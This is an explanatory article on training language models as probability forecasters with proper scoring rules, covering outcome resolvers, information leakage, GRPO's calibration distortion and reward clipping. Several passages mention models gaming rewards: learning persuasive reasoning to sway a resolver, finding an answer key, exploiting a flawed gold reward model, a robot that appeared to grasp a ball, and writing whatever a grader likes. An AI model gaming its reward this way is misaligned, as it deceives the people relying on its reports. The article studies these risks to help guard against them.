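The resolver makes the model understate most risks but overstate those below about 3.2%, where false alarms outnumber missed events. If the resolver never raised a false alarm, the model would understate every risk by 30%. A resolver that records "no" whenever it finds no news report would have roughly this effect. Anyone who has measured the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f on a hand-checked sample can recover the true risk as (p − f)/(1 − m − f), where p is the probability the model reports.

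If the resolver's errors are unrelated to the forecast, more training moves the model toward the figures in the table but not past them. The danger is greater when the model can affect the errors. For example, a resolver that reads the forecaster's reasoning along with the news might adopt the forecaster's view of an ambiguous event, and training would then reward persuasive reasoning. Developers can prevent this by never showing the resolver the forecast or the reasoning behind it.

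Faulty labels can also make a system unlearn things it had right, as in an incident Wahi describes where corrupted labels led a prompt optimiser to remove correct compliance rules. As a check, Wahi recommends planting cases with deliberately wrong recorded answers. A forecaster that confidently gives one of these answers may have found the answer key, though the match could also be a coincidence.

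### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

In both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments, the gold model was correct by definition. If a language model learned to exploit a flaw in the gold model itself, the researchers would have counted that as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They cite an earlier robot that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on those human judgements would have given that behaviour a high score.

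The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than a grader resembles reality. Gao and colleagues built the proxies on the same GPT-3 architecture as the other models in their experiment, and they warned that the synthetic results might be misleading if the reward models were substantially correlated. Aouad and colleagues reduced this concern by using proxies and a gold model from different families, but they too left tests with human preferences to future work. The 2022 models were also not capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues expected that their curves might not hold for models that were.

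For a bank, the true objective depends on which borrowers default, and no reward model can define that. The synthetic experiments show that a proxy's score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, but they cannot show at what point this would happen with a grader of loan forecasts. A developer could find out by training a model on a grader's marks for past loans, with the outcomes hidden from both model and grader, and then scoring successive versions of the model against the recorded defaults.

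## Experiments: training language models on how events turned out

A developer with an archive of past events can score forecasts without a grader, because the outcomes are already on record. Since 2025, several teams have trained language models to forecast news events, with rewards based on the probability the model reported and what happened.

### From a news archive to a reward

Training a forecaster takes thousands of scored forecasts, and waiting for the outcomes of new events could take months. The teams avoid the wait by using past events that happened after the model's initial training ended, so the outcomes weren't in its training data.

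One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* was whether the US government would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on imports from India before 1 March 2026. The cutoff was 15 January, so the model could read only news published by that day. A question like this goes through six steps:

1. A language model writes the question from news published by the cutoff date.
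2. A program collects relevant articles and leaves out everything published after the cutoff.
3. The model in training reads the question and the articles and produces several rollouts, each ending in a probability.
4. A separate model, the resolver, reads later news and records whether the event occurred.
5. A proper scoring rule turns each probability and the outcome into a reward.
6. A training method such as GRPO makes the better-rewarded rollouts more likely.

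Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread, which can distort an accuracy reward, so the teams left out this division in the last step, when training their best models.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of this design in *Future-as-Label*. Their resolver has no access to the forecasts, and they discard any event it cannot settle with high confidence. Discarding these events makes the recorded outcomes more reliable, but it may remove the kind of ambiguous case a forecaster will meet in real use.

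*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a pipeline that writes each question from an article that reports the answer. One of its questions is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The pipeline produces many questions with clear answers, but the wording of this one shows that someone will be confirmed. A model trained only on such questions would never have to estimate the chance that an event happens at all, which is what a bank needs to know about a default.

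### Keeping later information out

A model can earn a high reward without learning to forecast if any information about the outcome leaks to it. Xu et al. distinguish feature leakage, where the model's input contains information from after the cutoff, from parametric leakage, where the model's original training data already included the outcome.

Search engines are a common source of feature leakage. They can filter articles by date, but a publisher may have since updated an old article, and the ranking of results can reflect what later turned out to matter. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of news sites, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the event resolved.

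Questions can also leak their own answers. The team generated 744,963 candidate questions from about 248,000 articles, and more than 40% of those that passed the early checks had this problem. A second model rewrote the revealing phrases, and 52,183 questions (7%) passed all the filters. A model trained without removing the leaks became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints. A model trained with the leaks removed but without the other filters needed three times as much data and computation to perform as well as one trained with all the filters.

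The choice of which questions to include can reveal outcomes too. If a developer collects resolved questions in June, a question about whether a minister will resign before the end of the year can be among them only if the minister has already resigned, so the answer to every such question is yes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this by testing only on questions whose original closing date had passed. They also dated every test forecast after the last training outcome, and used another model to find and exclude questions whose news articles revealed later information. They trained the model on the questions in date order, and used each question only once because repeated passes led the model to memorise the outcomes.

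Parametric leakage is harder to rule out, since developers don't always publish the date at which a model's training data end. Turtel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B in their 2026 experiment and stated that all the training events came after its knowledge cutoff. But *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that Qwen3 models have no official cutoff and give inconsistent dates when asked. Their developers released them in April 2025, and the experiment's test forecasts began in February of that year, so some of the test events had probably happened before the release. Before the experiment's training, however, the model scored little better than a coin flip on the test questions, which suggests that it had learned few of the answers.

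### Early results

In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues used the Brier reward to train a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They later added 100,000 computer-generated questions. On 1,265 test questions, the Brier score fell from 0.215 for the untrained model to 0.190 for seven pooled forecasts from the trained one. The calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's much larger o1 model had a Brier score of 0.202 and a calibration error of 0.093, though part of the trained model's lead may come from pooling. Polymarket's prices were more accurate than every model's forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.151 and a calibration error of 0.043.

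The team also simulated buying or selling one share of every contract in the test. The trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. A forecaster can profit this way even if it is less accurate than the market, because each bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the price.

Training on the larger dataset sometimes produced gibberish or mixed languages, so the team subtracted reward for this and could add reward for a good explanation. The reward then depends partly on a grader again. The model still does best by reporting its honest probability, as long as the grader's score for the text doesn't depend on the forecast. A developer could check this by giving the grader similar explanations with high and low forecasts and comparing the scores.

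In 2026 Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with the log score on 5,120 generated questions. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 generated questions, its Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198. These improvements look large partly because the model started out barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. But the trained model beat an untrained model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions and 0.226 on the generated ones. Pooling seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B barely helped, so training did more than average out random variation.

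*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes the training of OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its forecasts of events between May and August 2025 were competitive with those of much larger commercial models. Training also improved its calibration on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

Mantic, a forecasting company, described its own experiment in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). It trained the model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament, using a log score rescaled so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Always answering 18.8%, the share of questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3. The background research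 and forecasting tools that Mantic supplied raised the score more than training did. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them.

Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. The model could have learned from the later training questions what happened after the test forecasts, which would inflate its score. The date rule in the 2025 experiment prevents this.

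Mantic also found that training was more stable with the Brier reward than with the log score, and suggests this may be because the Brier reward is bounded. The log score still worked well in the 2026 experiment, which kept reported probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Several of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Lightning Rod Labs, which has proprietary software for generating forecasting questions, employed three of the five researchers in the 2025 experiment and all four in the 2026 experiment. Thinking Machines supplied the training service that Mantic used. The OpenForecaster team, by contrast, worked at research institutes in Germany. Turtel and colleagues released their 2026 dataset and trained model, so outsiders can check at least that one.

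### Five accuracy rewards compared

In theory, reporting the honest probability is best under every strictly proper rule, so a developer might expect the choice of rule to matter little. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026) tests this by training five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different rule. Three of the five researchers worked at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software produced the questions.

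The scoring rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores, Beta(2,8), and Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50%. Each copy started from the same model and trained on the same 7,076 questions, about events 7 to 90 days ahead. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 questions, slightly less than one pass through the data, with eight rollouts per question. The researchers then collected five forecasts from each copy on each of 965 test questions. The AUC in the table again measures discrimination.

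| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

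The answer was "yes" for 28.5% of the test questions, and a forecaster who gave that figure every time would get a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's score was 9% better than this, and the Brier-trained model's was 19% better. Brier training improved the score by 0.012 to 0.031 (95% confidence interval), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test questions.

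The differences among the first four rules are much less certain. The researchers ran the log and Brier training three more times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in a run. The log-trained models then had a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier-trained ones, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the difference in AUC disappeared. The log models kept a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log run was less well calibrated than the best Brier run. The results also depended on how the test was scored, and Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score when the test used one forecast per question instead of five.

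Beta(8,8) did clearly worse on calibration, reducing the error only from 0.110 to 0.095. Its formula suggests why, since it gives a probability of 10% about 1,300 times less weight than 50%. When the model believes the risk is 10%, reporting 10% still earns the highest expected reward, but reporting 5% or 15% earns almost as much, so training does little to correct such errors. A developer who needs accurate estimates of low risks should avoid this rule, even though it is strictly proper.

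This explanation still rests on a single training run. The researchers used the same settings for every rule, and Beta(8,8) might do better with a different learning rate or longer training. The models trained for the same number of steps but used different amounts of computation, because the Beta(8,8) model's answers were about seven times as long as the spherical model's.

### Bias, information and noise

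Two models can reach the same Brier score in different ways, so the researchers used a method that attributes changes in the score to bias, information and noise. In the bank example, a model that overstates every default risk is biased. One that learns to recognise the warning signs in a loan file gains information. One that answers 15% and then 30% when asked twice about the same file is noisy.

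The table shows how much each source contributed to the estimated improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the model got worse in that respect.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

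Under every rule, more than half of the improvement came from reducing bias. The trained models also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, which suggests that the untrained model tended to overstate the chance that events would happen. Rewarding low risk figures would also have lowered the probabilities, so a developer can't distinguish it from accuracy training by checking whether they fell. The developer has to compare the probabilities with outcomes to see whether the lower figures are more accurate.

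Correcting a general tendency to overstate risk doesn't require learning anything about particular events. A developer might achieve much of this correction more easily by comparing the untrained model's past forecasts with outcomes and adjusting new forecasts by a formula. The gain in information is harder to obtain that way.

In the repeated runs, the Brier-trained models again had more information, while the log-trained models had less noise and less bias. If this holds elsewhere, the Brier reward would suit a bank that averages several forecasts for each loan, since averaging reduces noise, and the log reward would suit a bank that acts on a single forecast. The profiles for the other three rules come from one run each. All the percentages depend on a statistical model of how forecasts vary, and the estimated improvements differ from the measured ones by one to two percentage points.

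Taking the median of five forecasts improved accuracy with or without training. It lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the improvement from Brier training, and the Brier-trained model's score from 0.165 to 0.161.

### Missing evidence and misreported probabilities

In most of these experiments, the model received articles that another system had chosen. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon, trained GLM-4.5-Air to find its own evidence as well as make forecasts. On each forecast date, the model could search an archive of news published up to that day, read articles and run calculations before assigning a probability to every possible outcome. The reward was the negative Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted answers.

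A forecaster of this kind can miss relevant articles (an information gap) or draw the wrong probability from the articles it has (a reporting gap). Ye and colleagues proved that, if no later information leaks in, the two gaps add up exactly to the forecaster's expected extra loss compared with an ideal forecaster.

For example, suppose that a model reads a few articles about a firm that might default. The articles leave two situations equally likely. In one, the full archive would support a default risk of 10%, and in the other it would support 50%. The best report from the articles alone is therefore 30%, but the model reports 45%. With the squared difference between probabilities as the loss, the two gaps are:

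- information gap: the average of (0.10 − 0.30)² and (0.50 − 0.30)², or 0.04;
- reporting gap: (0.45 − 0.30)², or 0.0225.

The two gaps add up to 0.0625, the average squared difference between the report of 45% and the risk that the full archive supports. The model could reduce the first gap only by finding better evidence, but it could eliminate the second by changing its report from 45% to 30%.

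Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on 230 later ones from a collection called Forecast-Dojo. Most questions had several possible answers, so they summed the Brier score over all of them. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. The model did barely better than that before training, at 0.731, but training lowered its score to 0.626 and raised its hit rate from 41.6% to 50.5%. On a separate benchmark, FutureX, its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528.

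The trained model was nearly as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger general-purpose model, but still less accurate than the crowd. Judging by average log scores, the probability it gave to the actual outcome was typically about two-thirds of the crowd's, up from about half before training.

To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then gave both sets to four models that could not search for more. Lower Brier scores are better.

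| Model reading the articles | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models did better with the articles the trained model found, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of them had no connection with the training, so the trained model must have learned to find generally useful evidence. Reporting improved about four times as much. Given the same articles, the trained GLM-4.5-Air beat the untrained version by about 0.06.

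More than half of that reporting advantage, about 0.035, remained when neither version had articles to read. The untrained version's guesses from the question alone were worse than giving every answer the same probability. As in the comparison of five rewards, much of the benefit of training seems to come from correcting general forecasting habits.

Ye and colleagues also adapted the OpenForecaster training method to the same model. The Brier score improved on FutureX but worsened on Forecast-Dojo, from 0.731 to 0.765. OpenForecaster teaches a model to give one answer and its confidence, so Ye and colleagues had to divide the remaining probability evenly among the other answers, which worsens the score when a second answer is also likely. The method also trains on articles chosen in advance, whereas this test required the model to search. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well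 OpenForecaster works in the form its developers intended.

### Several forecasts of the same event

Researchers can use a single outcome to score forecasts made on different dates. If the evidence supported a 30% chance in March and a 70% chance in April, those were the best forecasts to report on those dates, whatever happened in May. Ye and colleagues turned their 1,028 training events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by using different forecast dates for the same event.

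Another copy of the model, trained on only one date per event, reached a Brier score of 0.668 on Forecast-Dojo, against 0.626 for the copy trained on several dates. Using several dates improved the score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the event's closing date and by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days ahead.

The two copies had the same amount of training at each step, but one was trained on almost four times as many different tasks. Some of its advantage may come from that greater variety, so a developer might gain as much or more from 3,965 separate events with one date each. But when new events are scarce, adding dates is an easy way to get more use from the available ones.

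Another version of the model could carry notes on its earlier conclusions from one date to the next. It did slightly worse than the version that started without notes each time. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the training didn't reward the model for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

### From news questions to loans

None of these results directly measures how well a model would estimate default risks. One difficulty is that the Brier score barely penalises understating the probability of rare events. If 100 of the 965 questions in the five-reward comparison had a true risk of 1% and a model reported 0.1% for all of them, its average Brier score would rise by less than 0.00001, about a thousandth of the margin of error on the improvement from training. The expected calibration error would rise by at most 0.001.

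The experiments also cover short periods. The median test forecast in Forecast-Dojo was only six days ahead, and the longest forecasts in the five-reward comparison were 90 days ahead. For one-year loans, a developer who wants outcomes that cannot be in the model's training data has to wait at least a year after those data end, and by then better models will probably be available. A bank's private loan records partly avoid this problem, because they are unlikely to be in the training data. But training data that cover the 2008 financial crisis still show that many loans made in 2007 went bad.

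Banks also have numerical records and long-established statistical models, and the news experiments did not compare language models with those statistical models. Xu et al. cite a study of numerical forecasting systems built around language models, in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A bank should therefore compare a trained language model with its existing model before replacing it. The language model may be more useful for reading news about a borrower than for estimating risk from payment history.

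The experiments also do not test rewards based on a grader's approval. They compare trained models with untrained ones, or one outcome-based reward with another, so they cannot show how much rewarding approval would distort the reported risk.

Every event used in training was already over, so no forecast could affect it. Turtel and colleagues did not test training that continues while people use the forecasts, and Xu et al. list the feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an open problem. A bank would face this feedback as soon as it used the model to set interest rates.

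## Experiments: training methods that distort a correct reward

Under a proper scoring rule, a model earns the highest expected reward by reporting its honest probability. But the training method turns rewards into updates, which are small changes to the model's weights, and these updates can push the model towards a different report. The best-documented example is a step in standard GRPO that the teams training on news events left out.

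### Why dividing by the spread favours extreme reports

GRPO gives each rollout a number called its advantage:

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε).

The mean and standard deviation come from the rollouts for the same question, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

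Subtracting the mean does no harm. Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, it shrinks the update by a fraction 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation can distort the reward because, although it rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor, that factor depends on what happened to the borrower.

Suppose four rollouts report 5%, 20%, 30% and 60% for a loan with a true risk of 20%. Under the Brier reward, their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.14 if the borrower repays and 0.27 if the borrower defaults. The first two columns of numbers show each reward minus the group mean, and the last two show the advantage averaged over both outcomes.

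| Reported risk | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.121 | −0.354 | +0.026 | +0.42 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.092 | +0.048 | +0.41 |
| 30% | +0.033 | +0.058 | +0.038 | +0.23 |
| 60% | −0.237 | +0.388 | −0.112 | −1.06 |

The honest report has the highest average advantage if we don't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives a report of 5% a higher average advantage than the honest one, because the standard deviation is smaller for repayments, which makes them count almost twice as much relative to defaults.

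Ye and colleagues derive a general formula for large groups. Division makes the model aim at a probability for each outcome k that is proportional to

q(k) / (σₖ + ε),

where q(k) is the true probability of that outcome and σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards if it occurs.

The distortion is larger when the model has already learned the right answer and its reports cluster around 20%. Near that point, changing a report by a small amount changes the Brier reward by 1.6 times that amount if the borrower defaults and by 0.4 times that amount if the borrower repays. The rewards are therefore four times as spread out after a default. If ε is negligible, the new target is

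(0.2 / 1.6) / (0.2 / 1.6 + 0.8 / 0.4) = 5.9%.

As the reports move down, the target moves down as well. For reports clustered around p and a true risk of q, the formula simplifies to

target odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

When q is below 50%, the last factor is less than 1, so the target is below the current report. A model that reached 5.9% would have a target of 1.5%, and at 1.5% the target would be 0.4%. Training therefore pushes any reported risk below 50% toward zero and any above 50% toward 100%. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

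Comparing a report of 19% with one of 20% shows why this happens. The lower report scores better by 0.0039 when the borrower repays and worse by 0.0161 when the borrower defaults, so on average it scores slightly worse. Division makes the gains and losses about the same size, and the lower report then comes out ahead because it scores better on the four loans in five that are repaid.

Changing the scoring rule would not help. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, the rewards of clustered reports are (1 − p)/p times as spread out after a default as after a repayment, so the formula for the odds stays the same. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) simulated the advantages under the log and Brier rewards and found this pattern in both.

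The problem can appear late in training. If the reports are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two standard deviations are equal and the division causes no distortion, so a model may improve at first and then become overconfident once its reports start to agree. The division also has little effect if the rewards differ by much less than ε. Ye and colleagues note that with three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

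### Tests with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec began with a simulation in which they knew the true probabilities. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a random true probability, and drew a yes or no answer for every question. A very simple model reported a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, and its reward was the log score. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%.

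They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a real laboratory experiment. The model had to estimate the chance that suppressing one gene would strongly affect a cell's pattern of gene activity. They also tested two other reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and PPO, which don't divide by the group's standard deviation. RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other rollouts, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

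| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Hit rate, simulation | Hit rate, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

The simulation's calibration error is almost exactly what we would expect from such extreme reports. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reports of 1% or 99% are off by 24 percentage points on average. The hit rate stays at 75% because every report is still on the same side of 50% as the true probability.

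The gene result probably overstates the damage a careful developer would see. Bereket and Leskovec tested all four models at the point in training where the other three methods performed best, although the GRPO model's reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier. They did this to see where standard GRPO would end up. They also balanced the data so that half the answers were "yes", although strong effects are naturally rare. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well any of the methods handles low risks.

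Ye and colleagues ran the same comparison on news events with GLM-4.5-Air, training it with the Brier reward and the log reward, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made the Brier and log scores worsen as training continued, while the hit rate barely changed. In Murphy's decomposition, most of this loss came from reliability, so the models still separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but their probabilities were too extreme.

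The results from the simulation, the laboratory data and the news events all match the formula, and leaving out the division does not lower the hit rate. A developer using a proper score as the reward therefore has little reason to keep the division.

### When a single outcome is too noisy

Even a correct update often points the wrong way because it depends on one outcome. For a loan with a true risk of 20%, an honest report scores 0.05 better than a report of 30% if the borrower repays and 0.15 worse if the borrower defaults. The advantage of honesty averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. It takes about 256 independent loans for the expected advantage to reach two standard errors. Extra rollouts per loan don't reduce this number because they are all scored against the same outcome.

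*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) found that this noise was a serious problem in American football. The model estimated the chance that the team with the ball would win, at different points in a game, and rewarding each forecast by the game's actual result made calibration worse. The researchers replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of past teams in a similar situation that went on to win. They also stopped applying the training updates to the model's written reasoning. With both changes, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market.

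Using the empirical rate reduces the noise while keeping the incentive for honesty. If r is the rate among n similar past cases, the reward −(p − r)² is still highest on average when the report p equals the true risk, provided the cases are alike. With n = 100, the standard deviation in the loan example falls from 0.08 to 0.008.

Similar cases are never identical, however, so using the group rate reduces noise in the reward but also biases it. Suppose firms with a certain credit rating and level of debt default 20% of the time, and one firm's file mentions that its largest customer has just gone bankrupt, which raises its risk to 50%. Scoring against individual outcomes would, on average, reward reporting 50% for such firms, whereas scoring against the group rate rewards ignoring the news and reporting 20%. Xu et al. note that grouping cases by similarity still leaves some noise because the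 number of cases is limited.

A model trained on such a rate may learn little more than the table of rates. In the football experiment, a simple statistical table and a much more powerful language model with no special training both matched the trained model's Brier score. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's slightly better score to live information that none of the three had. A bank in this position could use the table instead, which is cheaper and easier to inspect.

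A market price can also substitute for the outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025) trained small models to match the prices of 512 heavily traded questions on Polymarket. The smallest model's average log score, measured against those prices, rose from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the model learned to agree with the market. The reward therefore trains the model to repeat the market's errors, and it can't be used for most bank loans because they have no market price.

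### When updates corrupt the reasoning

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. If a loan with a 20% risk happens to default, the rollout with a forecast of 60% gets a positive advantage, and training makes all of its text more likely, including any misreading of the firm's accounts. In the football experiment, Singh and colleagues found that training on the final probability made the reasoning incoherent.

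They tried two ways to prevent this. The first had the model report a probability with no written reasoning, which is how it matched the market's calibration. The second used a gradient mask, which lets the model write its reasoning but excludes those words from the update, so training changes only the final number. The mask preserved reasoning that led sensibly to the forecast.

A mask also prevents the reasoning from improving. Ye and colleagues' news-forecasting agent learned to find more useful articles, which it could not have done if the updates had applied only to its final probabilities. A bank that wants a model to get better at reading loan files would have to accept some risk of corrupted reasoning.

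*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the opposite mask, which excludes the answer from training and trains only the reasoning. Its reward comes from statistics on the model's own answers instead of from correct ones. The model can most easily earn more of that reward by repeating common answers regardless of the question, so excluding the answer makes sense. With an accuracy reward, the number is the only part of the response scored directly against the outcome.

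Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe a related weakness of forecasting questions. Compared with other reasoning tasks, these questions make it easier for a model to earn reward without learning to reason properly. On a yes-or-no question, for example, a bad argument still has a good chance of reaching the right answer. The researchers suggest adding subquestions and other rewards that check more of the argument. If a grader supplies those rewards, however, the model may learn to write whatever the grader likes.

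### Why single outcomes work in some experiments

Several teams trained models on single outcomes without these failures. Examples include the 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues and the comparison of five rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

The number of independent outcomes is one likely reason for the difference. The successful experiments used thousands of separate events. In football, more than a hundred plays can share one final result, so a large set of plays contains far fewer independent outcomes than plays. Ye and colleagues also reused each outcome, but for only about four forecast dates.

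The effect of noise also depends on what the model has to learn. If it overstates every risk by 10 percentage points, every question in the training set provides evidence of the error, and the noise averages out. If it misjudges only firms with one unusual feature, perhaps 20 questions are relevant, far fewer than the 256 in the example above. This fits the comparison of five rewards, in which more than half of the estimated improvement came from reducing a general bias. It also fits the warning from Xu et al. that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some setups, encourage a model to report overall base rates.

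Levy's thesis tested the effect of noise more directly. Levy trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy was rewarded based on the correct answer. For others, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100 and otherwise became 0. The copy trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right. The copies trained on random outcomes averaged 65%, slightly below the 67.5% of a copy rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

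The model therefore seemed to learn nothing useful from random outcomes, but Levy kept GRPO's division in this test. The formula above suggests that this division would push the answers toward 0 or 100, and so away from every correct answer. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that keeping the division weakened the thesis's results on training with outcomes. The test also used only 512 examples.

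Division is a less convincing explanation for another of Levy's results. Models with up to 14 billion parameters, trained on real outcomes and able to consult old versions of Wikipedia, settled on reporting 50% for every question, whereas the formula predicts extreme reports. Size alone can't explain the failure, because Turtel and colleagues succeeded with a 14-billion-parameter model in 2025. But Turtel's team gave their model news articles, while Levy's models had to find their own evidence and may have found too little to do better than 50%.

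A post on the forum LessWrong, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, argues that noisy outcomes should not be an obstacle in principle, because language models already learn from noisy data when they predict the next word of a text. A good prediction is sometimes penalized because the writer made a typing error, but these errors average out as training continues with smaller and smaller updates. The comparison is reasonable, but a forecaster gets only one outcome for a whole page of reasoning, rather than a target at every word, so it may need a very large number of events before the noise averages out.

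### Clipping very low risks

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* keeps the log score finite by treating forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1%. Reports of 0.1%, 0.01% and zero therefore earn the same reward, so the model can't learn in training to distinguish risks below 0.1%.

Another version of the floor does more harm. Ye and colleagues consider a log score that applies the floor only to the probability given to the actual outcome. A report of zero then counts as 0.1% if the borrower defaults but still earns full marks if the borrower repays. They prove that this score is not proper, since zero beats the honest report for any true risk below 0.1%. Their formula implies that the problem extends further, with zero the best report for any true risk below about 0.27%.

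Levy did not let the log reward fall below −5. With single outcomes, that limit is equivalent to a floor of this kind at about 0.67%, and reporting zero would earn the highest expected reward for risks up to about 1.8%. Many good corporate loans have a one-year default risk in that range. A developer can avoid the worst of this distortion by applying the limit to the whole report, so that zero counts as 0.1% whichever outcome occurs, and by setting the limit well below the smallest risk that matters.

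PPO and many versions of GRPO use a different kind of clipping, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec tried loose and very strict limits in their simulation, and neither biased the reported probabilities.

### Penalties for drift and for invalid answers

Even when the reward is a proper score, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model changes the best report, because the model has to balance accuracy against staying close to the original.

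Suppose an untrained model's reports for a loan average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true risk is 20%. If the penalty applies only to the report and the reports are roughly normally distributed, the best average report under the Brier reward is

(m/v + 2q/β) / (1/v + 2/β),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the original reports, q is the true risk and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.02, the average report is 30%, halfway between the old habit and the truth. With β at 0.001, it is 21%. Bereket and Leskovec used a coefficient of 0.001 in the gene experiment, and the models trained without division were still well calibrated. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* leaves out the penalty so that only the scoring rule determines the reward.

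Answers without a valid probability also need a reward. In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues describe two options under the Brier reward, −1 (the worst possible score) and −0.25. An honest forecast never averages worse than −0.25, because its expected loss, q(1 − q), is at most 0.25, so the −0.25 penalty doesn't make an invalid answer better than an honest one. But a badly calibrated model can average worse than −0.25 on some questions, and it could then gain by giving an invalid answer instead of learning a better one.

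### Drift toward 0% and 100%

Long training on the same questions can push a model's forecasts to the extremes, even if each update follows the scoring rule. Each question has the same outcome on every pass, so a model that memorises the questions will learn to report 0% or 100% to match it, because that earns the most reward. The model may then be just as confident on new questions.

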